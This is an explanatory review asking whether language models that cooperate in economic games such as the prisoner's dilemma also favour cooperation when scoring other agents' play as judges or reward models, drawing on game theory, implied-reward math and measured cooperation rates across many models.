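# Do language models that cooperate in games also reward cooperation when they judge?

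## Playing a game and scoring someone else's play

Researchers have for some years tested large language models on the games that experimental economists use to study people, in which a player can gain at a partner's expense or accept less so that both do well. Some models cooperate readily in these games, and some hardly ever do. Developers also use language models to score what another program did, and sometimes train that program on the score. If the way a model plays predicted how it scores, developers could tell from its play what kind of play it rewards.

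Suppose a language model plays ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The model cooperates in nine of the ten rounds. In a new conversation, a researcher then shows the same model the record of a match between two other agents and asks it to score the first agent from 1 to 10. Both agents cooperated for six rounds, the first agent defected in the seventh, and both defected in the last three. The first agent finished with 26 points and the second with 21, whereas each would have finished with 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

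The model could reasonably give a high score because the first agent won, or a low score because the defection in round seven set off a collapse that left both agents worse off. The model's own nine cooperative moves are not enough to predict which score it will give.

A model acting as a player chooses actions and receives payoffs, which may be real or only stated. A model acting as a judge scores or labels the behaviour of others and has no payoff in the game. The judge reads a trajectory, which is a record of the moves, any messages and the outcome.

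### The games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by four payoffs ordered T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S ("sucker") for cooperating alone. Defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and each gets P instead of R. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

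The public goods game extends the same problem to a group. Each of n members receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number b, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides it equally among the members. Each member therefore gets back only b/n of a unit for every unit they contribute. *Social norms and human cooperation* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) gives an example in which members start with 20 units and b is 2, so each ends with 20 if nobody contributes and 40 if everybody contributes everything.

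In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. Because refusing a low offer costs the second player money, economists interpret it as punishment.

In the donation game, cooperating means giving someone else a benefit b at a cost c to oneself, with b larger than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes the version in which two people can each donate to the other. Each gets b − c if both donate and nothing if both refuse, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Research on reputation usually has one donor at a time and adds onlookers, who update the donor's reputation after seeing the choice, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes. In *How large language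 models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), the onlookers judge donors by standards taken from language models.

Third-party punishment also has an onlooker, but this one must pay to punish. In an example from *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006), the first player keeps $90 of a $100 stake and gives $10 to the second, while the onlooker holds $50. The onlooker can pay $10 to take $30 from the first player, which leaves the three with $60, $10 and $40. This onlooker resembles a judge in having nothing to gain from how the other two behave. But because punishing costs $10, an onlooker who lets the first player off may approve of the split or may simply prefer to keep the money. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests cooperation and the enforcement of norms separately in language models,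 using the dictator game, prisoner's dilemma and public goods game for cooperation and the ultimatum and punishment games for enforcement.

### How a model plays and how it judges

To make a language model play a game, a researcher writes the game out as text and has a program read the choice from the reply. The prompts in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) have three parts: the rules with their payoffs, a history of the rounds so far, and a request for the next move. The options are labelled with neutral letters, such as J and F, that change from trial to trial, so that a bias toward a word or position is not mistaken for a tendency to cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labels the options blue and yellow, following an earlier study, and leaves out the game's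 name and the prison story so that the model is less likely to recognise the scenario. Its program repeats the prompt until the model replies with only B or Y.

Other prompts are less neutral. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) opens by instructing the model to maximise its own total score, suggests strategies to look out for, and names the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". A model that defects after reading that instruction is doing what it was told, so its defection is poor evidence of what it would do without the instruction. The option names could bias results the other way, because a model may choose "Cooperate" for the word alone.

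A model playing a game is prompted to choose its next move, while a model judging a game is prompted with a trajectory, the record of what a player did. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a judging prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (in words or through examples), the episode turned into text, and a question about whether the behaviour meets the objective. A small program converts "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0, and a learning agent receives the number as its reward. This number is a proxy reward because it stands in for a reward function that somebody would otherwise have to write by hand. Judges can also score on a finer scale, as in *Sotopia-RL* (2025), where the evaluator reads a whole social episode and one agent's private goal, then rates how far the agent achieved it, for example 9 out of 10.

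A prompt to play a game and a prompt to score someone else's play can both leave the objective open, which leaves room for the model's own leanings to show. If the prompt asks for the outcome with the greatest total welfare, the answer tests whether the judge can add up the payoffs. Kwon and colleagues also asked GPT-3 which outcomes the two players should select, without giving an objective. Its answers were close to random, and it often invented payoffs. So an open question is necessary for seeing a judge's leanings, but it reveals little if the model is too weak to follow the game.

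### The same four outcomes under different criteria

The payoffs from the opening example show how much a score depends on the criterion. In a single round, A is the agent being judged and B is its partner.

| A's move, B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
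| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A judge that goes by A's payoff ranks A's lone defection first (5), then mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1) and A's lone cooperation (0). A judge that goes by the sum of both payoffs ranks mutual cooperation first (6), then the two outcomes where only one player defects (5 each), and mutual defection last (2). A judge that goes by the smaller payoff also ranks mutual cooperation first (3), but puts mutual defection second (1) and the two outcomes with one defector last (0 each). Philosophers call this last criterion Rawlsian, after John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

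The cooperation premium measures how much a judge favors cooperation. It is the judge's average score for cooperative trajectories minus its average score for matched uncooperative ones. Matched trajectories have the same game, length and wording and, as far as possible, the same moves by the partner. Suppose three judges each use one column of the table as their score, and B cooperates half the time.

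- For the judge that goes by A's payoff, cooperation averages 1.5 and defection averages 3, a premium of −1.5.
- With the sum as the score, the averages are 5.5 and 3.5 and the premium is +2.
- With the smaller payoff they are 1.5 and 0.5, a premium of +1.

That +1 is the average of two opposite effects. When B cooperates, A's cooperation raises the smaller payoff from 0 to 3; when B defects, it lowers the smaller payoff from 1 to 0. A judge of this type therefore rewards cooperation with cooperators and penalizes cooperation with defectors. The judge that adds up payoffs rewards cooperation with either kind of partner. It gives its highest score to mutual cooperation, but cooperating raises A's score by only one point when B cooperates (from 5 to 6) and by three when B defects (from 2 to 5), so the incentive to cooperate is strongest when B exploits A. Two judges with similar premiums can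 thus train quite different agents.

Kwon and colleagues tried two further criteria. Equality, meaning equal payoffs, does not distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Every outcome except mutual defection meets this criterion, including those where only one player defects. These criteria are also useful for describing a player's reasons. The judge in *CoopEval* (2026) sorts written reasoning into categories that include individual utility maximization, social welfare maximization and inequity aversion, and one text may fall into several.

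Changing the payoffs can lead a judge that scores play by the players' total payoff to rate steady cooperation below taking turns exploiting each other. Affonso's set of games includes a "harsh" prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 0, for a total of 7, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3, for a total of 6. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would therefore average 3.5 each per round instead of 3. Some definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude such games by requiring that R, each player's payoff for mutual cooperation, be at least half of T + S, the sum of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. Payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 meet this requirement, but those in the harsh version do not.

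Human observers also judge players by more than total payoff. Fehr and Fischbacher report an experiment in which observers of a prisoner's dilemma could pay to punish the players. The observers punished defection against a cooperator most heavily, even though mutual defection leaves the smallest total payoff. Of the observers, 45.8% punished a defector whose partner had cooperated, and only 20.8% punished one whose partner had also defected. These percentages are rough because there were only 24 observers, but average spending on punishment also differed widely, at about 3.4 units in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

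A judge may also simply give the winner the higher score. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had language models play 22 social games and had a language-model judge score transcripts. When two players from the same episode were compared, the judge's scores agreed with the game's result 92.5% of the time, counting ties in the judge's scores as half an agreement. Eighteen of the 22 games are competitive, so the overall figure doesn't show how the judge would score a prisoner's dilemma. A judge that favored whoever finished ahead in that game would score a lone defector highest and treat mutual cooperation and mutual defection alike, as draws.

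### Carry-over and three claims about it

The basic measure of how a model plays is its cooperation rate, the share of its choices that are cooperative. This rate depends on the partner's strategy. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In a ten-round game, it cooperates in every round with a partner who always cooperates, but only in the first with one who always defects. Cooperation rates are therefore comparable between models only if the models faced the same opponents, in the same games and under the same instructions.

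Carry-over is the extent to which a model's cooperation rate as a player predicts its cooperation premium as a judge. With enough models one could fit a straight line:

premium = α + β × cooperation rate + error

If the cooperation rate runs from 0 to 1, β is the difference in premium that the line predicts between a model that never cooperates and one that always does. A β near zero means no carry-over, and a negative β would mean that models that cooperate more as players give cooperation a smaller premium as judges. β can't be estimated from one model, because lines of any slope can pass through a single point.

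Carry-over is easily confused with a weaker claim, that language models on average favour cooperation both when they play and when they judge. Suppose ten models have cooperation rates spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and each scores cooperative trajectories two points higher than uncooperative ones. On average they cooperate half the time, and they all reward cooperation, but knowing how often one of them cooperates would not help a developer predict how it scores.

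The claim that models which cooperate more also reward cooperation more is about differences between models. It could be true even if most models defected when playing and preferred defectors when judging, as long as the few that cooperated were also the few that preferred cooperators.

A stronger, causal claim is that changing how a model plays changes the scores it gives. To test this, researchers could make one model more cooperative, for instance by training it further on game moves, then compare the premium before and after using the same judging prompt. A correlation between models cannot replace that experiment, because something else may drive both measures. Affonso found that a model's developer accounts for more of the variation in cooperation than its size or generation does. A company whose training encourages talk of fairness in every setting could well produce models that both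 cooperate and reward cooperation, even if their play has no effect on their judging. The many other differences between companies' models could also hide a real effect of play on scores.

The question combines a correlational claim, that models which cooperate more in games also reward cooperation more when they judge, with a causal one, that making a model more cooperative leads it to reward cooperation more. The correlation, whatever its cause, is enough for someone choosing a judge from existing models. But someone who plans to train a model to cooperate and then have it score other agents needs the causal claim to be true.

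## Why the two could match or come apart

A language model plays and judges with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the same assistant training shaped both behaviours. Training that encourages talk of fairness could lead a model both to cooperate and to reward cooperation. Affonso found that, in the reasoning they wrote while playing, Anthropic's models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models did. A judge that writes out its reasons before giving a score could draw on the same ideas.

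But a model's output also depends on the prompt, and how a model behaves in one game may not predict how it behaves even in another game. In Affonso's data, differences between models in trust games roughly followed their differences in cooperation, but models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained over a sum of money. Models that differ in how much they cooperate might likewise judge cooperation similarly.

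### The reward implied by a trained model

A mathematical result about training seems to tie behaviour to evaluation more tightly. Developers often train assistants on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. The older method first fits a reward model, which learns from these preferences to output a number for how good a reply is. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model, because the trained language model already implies a reward:

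r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives that reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The positive number β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the reference. Z(x) depends only on the prompt and makes the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. When the training problem is solved exactly, each reply's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Solving that equation for r gives the formula above.

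The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies. If x is a prompt to play the prisoner's dilemma, the difference in implied reward between cooperating and defecting depends only on how training changed the odds between the two moves. This suggests, but does not establish, that a model trained to cooperate also values cooperation.

Even for the player's own prompt, however, the implied reward can be higher for the action the model takes less often, because it depends on how training changed the odds of cooperation, not on their final level. Suppose a reference model cooperates 5% of the time and training raises this to 20%. The implied reward is then about 1.56β higher for cooperation, although the model still defects four times in five. If training instead lowers cooperation from 95% to 90%, the implied reward is about 0.75β higher for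 defection, although the model still cooperates nine times in ten.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a similar gap between judging and producing answers to a puzzle. They trained a small model on pairs of candidate routes through a network, where only one route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, the model's implied reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not produce a single correct route itself. This is possible because the implied reward depends on how much a route's probability has risen relative to the reference model, and a very small probability can rise a lot and still be small.

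The larger difficulty is that the judge answers a different prompt from the player. The implied reward compares moves such as "J" and "F" for the player's prompt and scores such as "8" and "3" for the judge's, and the formula does not connect the two comparisons. It also does not compare replies to different prompts, because Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The cooperation premium requires comparing across prompts, since each trajectory makes a new prompt.

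A researcher could tie judging to playing by using the player's implied reward as the judge, showing the model each position from someone else's match and adding up the implied rewards of the recorded moves. In practice, people ask a judge for a verdict, which can give different results from the implied reward even with the same underlying model. Razin and colleagues compared the implied reward with two other ways of scoring a reply: adding a layer that outputs a number, and asking the model whether the reply is good and taking the probability of "Yes". With the same starting models and training data, the implied reward depended more on the exact words. Raising it for one reply could leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another reply with the same meaning. It was therefore less accurate on paraphrased or translated replies, though it did as well or better when the subject changed to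 mathematics or code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had earlier found it consistently less accurate than a separately trained reward model. A learned preference for replying "J" may thus have little effect on how the model scores a sentence saying somebody cooperated.

### Why a defector might reward cooperation

A player pays for its own cooperation, and a judge pays nothing for the cooperation it approves. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, give a condition that shows where the cost falls. In their model, a donor who can help at a cost c does best to help a recipient of good reputation only if

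[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] Δv > c

R(G,C) and R(G,D) are the probabilities that onlookers call a donor good after the donor helps or refuses, respectively. Δv is the long-term value of being called good, which in the simplest version equals b, the benefit of being helped. Suppose b is 3 and c, the cost of helping, is 1. If onlookers call every helper good and every refuser bad, helping brings a later benefit of 3, so a self-interested donor helps. If they call 60% of helpers and 40% of refusers good, helping raises the donor's chance of being called good by only 20 percentage points. That is worth 0.6, less than the cost, so the donor refuses. As an onlooker, the same donor can still call other helpers good without contradiction, because onlookers don't bear the cost of helping.

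This no-stake argument explains why a gap is possible but not which way a judge will lean, because a purely self-interested judge with nothing at stake has no reason to prefer any score. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to language models, since the points they play for are usually just numbers in a prompt, and in that sense the player has no stake either. It does apply to a model that plays as though the points were its own and stops doing so when it judges. Prompting a judge to imagine itself as the donor might restore the stake, but in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* this moved different models' judgements in different directions.

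A stated criterion can separate judging from playing more completely. Suppose one model cooperates 5% of the time and another 95%, and both are told to score matches by the players' total payoff. If both follow the instruction, they give the same scores and the same premium, so carry-over is zero. Developers who use a model as a reward function usually state an objective, which leaves less room for carry-over.

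### Cooperation as a means or as an end

A model may also cooperate only to earn more points. In ten rounds against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs from the opening example, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points and one who always defects gets 14. The highest possible score is 32, which a player gets by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. A player who cares only about points will cooperate 90% of the time against this opponent.

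A model that cooperates only to gain from later rounds has reason to defect in the last one, while a model that values cooperation for itself has reason to keep cooperating. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated with generous partners in the last round, while GPT 5.2 always defected. Affonso cautions that a model which cooperates to the end may not be inclined to work out that defecting has become safe, so last-round cooperation is uncertain evidence that the model values cooperation for itself.

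Suppose the points-minded player becomes a judge and scores others by the points they won. It rates the 32-point match above the 30-point one, so it rewards the final betrayal. But it also rates steady cooperation far above steady defection, 30 against 14, so its premium is large and positive in matches against tit-for-tat. In a single round, its premium is negative, as the earlier payoff table showed. A judge that valued cooperation as an end would keep a positive premium in both settings. Tests that use only long matches against partners who retaliate could therefore fail to distinguish a judge that values cooperation only as a means from one that values it as an end.

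Equilibrium reasoning can lead a player to defect from the first round. Defecting scores more in round ten, whatever the partner does. If both players expect defection in round ten, cooperating in round nine cannot win any goodwill, so they defect there too, and the argument, called backward induction, runs back to round one. In a sample reply that Affonso prints, GPT-5 Nano justifies its defection by calling it the dominant strategy, the move that scores more whatever the other player does. A model can make that claim about points and also recognise that both players would be better off cooperating, and a judge is not asked which move to make. The reasoning probably carries over more to a judge asked "How well did A play?" than to one asked "How well did A treat B?", because only the first question calls for the same calculation.

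### Action rules and assessment rules

Biologists and economists who study reputation have long treated acting and judging as separate. In what they call indirect reciprocity, people help others to earn a good reputation, which then brings them help from third parties. A social norm in models of this process consists of an action rule for whether to help a given partner and an assessment rule for whether an observer should call someone good or bad after seeing what they did. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) likewise treats how to act and how to assess as two decisions that together determine everyone's reputation.

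The same action rule can go with several assessment rules. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) describe the "leading eight", norms that produce nearly full cooperation when everyone adopts them and that resist invasion by players who act differently. The eight norms have eight different assessment rules but only two action rules. Six of them prescribe the same action in every situation, but a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good under three of the six and becomes bad under the other three. An observer therefore couldn't tell from a player's choices which of the six assessment rules that player uses.

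The theory links action to assessment through incentives. Under Kim and Murase's condition, donors help when onlookers' judgements make helping worthwhile. But this connects a donor's choice to other people's judgements, not the donor's own. To test whether a norm is stable, Glynatsi and colleagues introduce rare players who follow a different action rule but share everyone else's assessment rule. So it is ordinary in the theory for a player to never help and still agree that refusing to help a good person is bad.

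### Approving a refusal to help

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) and *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) compare four common assessment rules. Under all four, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad one by refusing. The rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation.

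| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

In one scenario that Yamamoto and colleagues gave to participants, a restaurant worker named Alice often takes time off from the night shift for selfish reasons, and her colleagues dislike her for it. She asks Bob to take over her shift, and he refuses. Bob counts as bad under image scoring and shunning, but as good under simple standing and stern judging.

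Approving of Bob's refusal can help sustain cooperation. Under image scoring, Bob must either help somebody who does not help others or damage his own reputation and give others a reason to refuse him. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls this the scoring dilemma. All the leading eight norms avoid it by letting a good donor refuse a bad recipient and remain good. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated 64 tribes, each with its own norm, and let the norms of defeated tribes shift toward those of the victors. Stern judging emerged as the winning norm, and in a separate comparison image scoring did considerably worse than the other norms they tried. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* summarises earlier work that also found stern judging supports the most cooperation, with simple standing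 close behind, while shunning and image scoring generally cannot keep cooperation above 50%.

The same holds in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled a three-player public goods game and found 128 norms that kept cooperation high even when contributing brought very little return. All of them count it as good when a good player withholds a contribution because one of the other two has a bad reputation.

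This ranking assumes that everyone agrees about reputations. Kawakatsu and colleagues explain that when opinions are private, a refusal that seems justified to the donor can look selfish to an onlooker, and the resulting loss of reputation can spread until cooperation collapses. A language-model judge has a similar problem if it sees only a single round, without the partner's history, because it cannot distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

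People do not clearly follow any of the four rules. Yamamoto and colleagues ran three experiments of 200 participants, and in each the median rating for refusing a bad recipient was 9, the midpoint of a scale from 3 to 15. The ratings clustered around the middle instead of forming two peaks, as they would have if some people approved and others disapproved. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) had already proposed a norm under which an encounter with a bad recipient does not change the donor's reputation. A judge that gives such refusals a middle score may therefore be close to ordinary human opinion.

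If "good" scores 1, "bad" scores 0 and half the recipients have bad reputations, the cooperation premium is 1 for image scoring, 0.5 for both simple standing and shunning, and 0 for stern judging, which rewards help to good recipients exactly as much as it penalises help to bad ones. If more than half the recipients are bad, the premium for stern judging is negative. Yet stern judging is the rule that best sustains cooperation when reputations are public, so a low premium need not mean that a judge is hostile to cooperation. Calculating the premium separately for good and bad recipients would distinguish stern judging from a judge that is indifferent to cooperation. It would not distinguish simple standing from shunning, which both have a premium of 1 with good recipients and 0 with bad ones. Those two can be told apart by their scores, because any action towards a bad recipient scores 1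 under simple standing and 0 under shunning.

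## How much language models cooperate when they play

Language models differ widely in how much they cooperate as players, and researchers need this variation to estimate how much cooperation carries over from playing to judging. In *Nicer than Humans* (2024), as summarised in Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated at least as often as a typical person. Later experiments with more models found a wider range of cooperation rates, from almost zero to far above the human average.

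### Cooperation rates of 25 models

The largest set of measurements comes from Affonso, who had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. The cooperation rate covers ten of those games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about sharing a resource, a restaurant bill and space in a crowded bar. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds in advance.

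Sixteen of the 25 models, most of them cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each pairing in each game. The other nine, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only scripted opponents, with one trial of each pairing. Each of these nine models' cooperation rates therefore comes from 56 to 90 trials, compared with 262 to 616 for each of the other sixteen. The table shows eight of the 25 models. Its last two columns show how often a model cooperated in the round after its partner cooperated or defected, respectively.

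| Model | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

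People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so they fall near the middle of this range.

The frontier models faced different opponents from the others, but that explains little of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, because GPT-5 Nano defected even after its partner had cooperated. Among models with middling cooperation rates, the mix of opponents can change the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less overall than GPT-5.4, but it was slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Its partners cooperated in only half of the rounds, compared with about two thirds for GPT-5.4's partners.

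A model's developer roughly predicts its cooperation rate. The average is about 60% for Anthropic's models, 35% for Google's and 30% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Over successive generations, the rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3).

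Both companies had models that didn't follow the company's overall trend. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% versus 56.2%). *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* reports that OpenAI's rate rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2, though only GPT-5.2 had to explain every move. A developer who chose a judge by how it plays would have to measure cooperation again for each new version.

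### The last round

Behaviour in the last round is some evidence of whether a model cooperated only to earn more points. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6% of the time in round nine and 56.9% in round ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 58.9%. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 54.1% to zero. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, while Gemini 3 Pro builds up trust and then exploits it. But as noted earlier, the Claude models may not have inferred that defecting had become safe. The description also doesn't fit all of Anthropic's frontier models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell from 60.9% to 32.2%.

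Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, but it may have been reciprocating as usual rather than betraying its partner in the other 43%. Many of its scripted opponents defected often. If it still cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected, it would reach 57% if about six in ten partners had cooperated in round nine.

Cooperation in the last round also depends on the set-up. In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, where games lasted 20 rounds and the prompt described the partner's reputation, Gemini 3 always cooperated at the end with generous partners of good reputation. The three newer models in that experiment had almost the same overall cooperation rates, between 52% and 57%, even though GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet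 4.6 made opposite choices in the last round with generous partners. If models judged as they play, those two might score a last-round betrayal very differently, and it would be impossible to predict this from their overall cooperation rates.

### Cooperation and bargaining

Affonso's comparison between games comes close to a test of carry-over, because it measures how well a model's cooperation in one role predicts its behaviour in another. The match was fairly good for trust games, in which a player sends money, which triples on the way, to a partner who may return some of it. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66, which matches their places at opposite ends of the cooperation ranking. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception, with a trust score of 0.59 but a cooperation rate of only 19.9%.

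The more cooperative models did not bargain less aggressively. In the Nash demand game, for example, two players each ask for a share of 100 tokens without seeing the other's request. If the requests add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. When the 16 mostly inexpensive models played this game with each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, and the more cooperative models did not ask for less. Affonso concludes that cooperation and aggressiveness in bargaining are separate dimensions.

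The data support a weaker conclusion. Affonso describes a model that cooperates 70% of the time and bargains no more softly than others, but none of the 16 models in this comparison cooperated more than 57% of the time. Affonso also reports demands of 32 to 41% from Anthropic's models in the Nash demand game and higher demands from OpenAI's newest models, which suggests some link with cooperation. The rules also encourage demands near half, since a higher demand risks getting nothing and a lower one gives tokens away. Demands were so close together that there was little variation for cooperation to predict.

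A model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma poorly predicted its behaviour in a related game of haggling over tokens, even though it chose moves and received payoffs in both. A judge does neither, so the rate could well predict its judgments even less accurately. On the other hand, a judge that scores a prisoner's dilemma is dealing with the same game, and a question about how two players treated each other may be closer to cooperation than haggling is.

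### One model, several cooperation rates

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time in Affonso's experiment but almost never in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and sampled each decision ten times. Seven other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, also defected essentially every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. Models that cooperate in longer games to earn more points would be expected to defect here, because a single round leaves no chance of a later reward.

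Kundu and colleagues could reverse the result by telling the models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. A model that expects its partner to make the same choice can reason that cooperating will earn it more. In the models' written reasoning, as classified by another language model, the player's own gain was an important consideration throughout, and the total welfare of both players was mostly absent. So a model can cooperate every time without showing any sign that it values its partner's payoff.

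Cooperation also changes when the incentives stay the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) described the payoffs as penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 10 for a lone cooperator whose partner gets 0. They multiplied all four numbers by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. Like a change of currency, this should have no effect in standard game theory. Their main analysis covers 10,000 pairs of players, with both players in each pair using the same model.

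| Model | Lowest rate across the ten scales | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

The lowest and highest of ten measurements would differ somewhat by chance, but statistical tests found a real effect of scale in every model. The change in ranking matters more than the size of the gaps for whether cooperation in games carries over to judging. Grok 4.20 was the least cooperative of the five models at its lowest point and the most cooperative at its highest. A researcher comparing these cooperation rates with the same models' scores as judges could therefore find a positive slope with one set of units and a negative slope with another.

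The prompts also called each player either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when called selfish than when called cooperative. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did so at the larger scales too. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models. The wording of the prompts may explain part of these language differences, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told players to maximise a reward.

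### Correct answers and unchanged play

A model can also cooperate where cooperation helps nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. Everyone keeps their remaining units if the group collects 120 in total; otherwise, everyone loses them with probability p.

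Under an equal split, each player contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, so contributing is better for the group only when the risk p is above one half. Four of the five models, when playing with copies of themselves, contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. At zero risk, where contributions are wasted, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B gave 18 to 21 units each, and Grok 4.20 gave 37.

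Huynh and colleagues' original prompt did not give the players a goal. When they added that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk. Their earlier contributions look like what they do by default when they have no stated goal. A judge with no stated goal may also fall back on a default, but it could be a different one.

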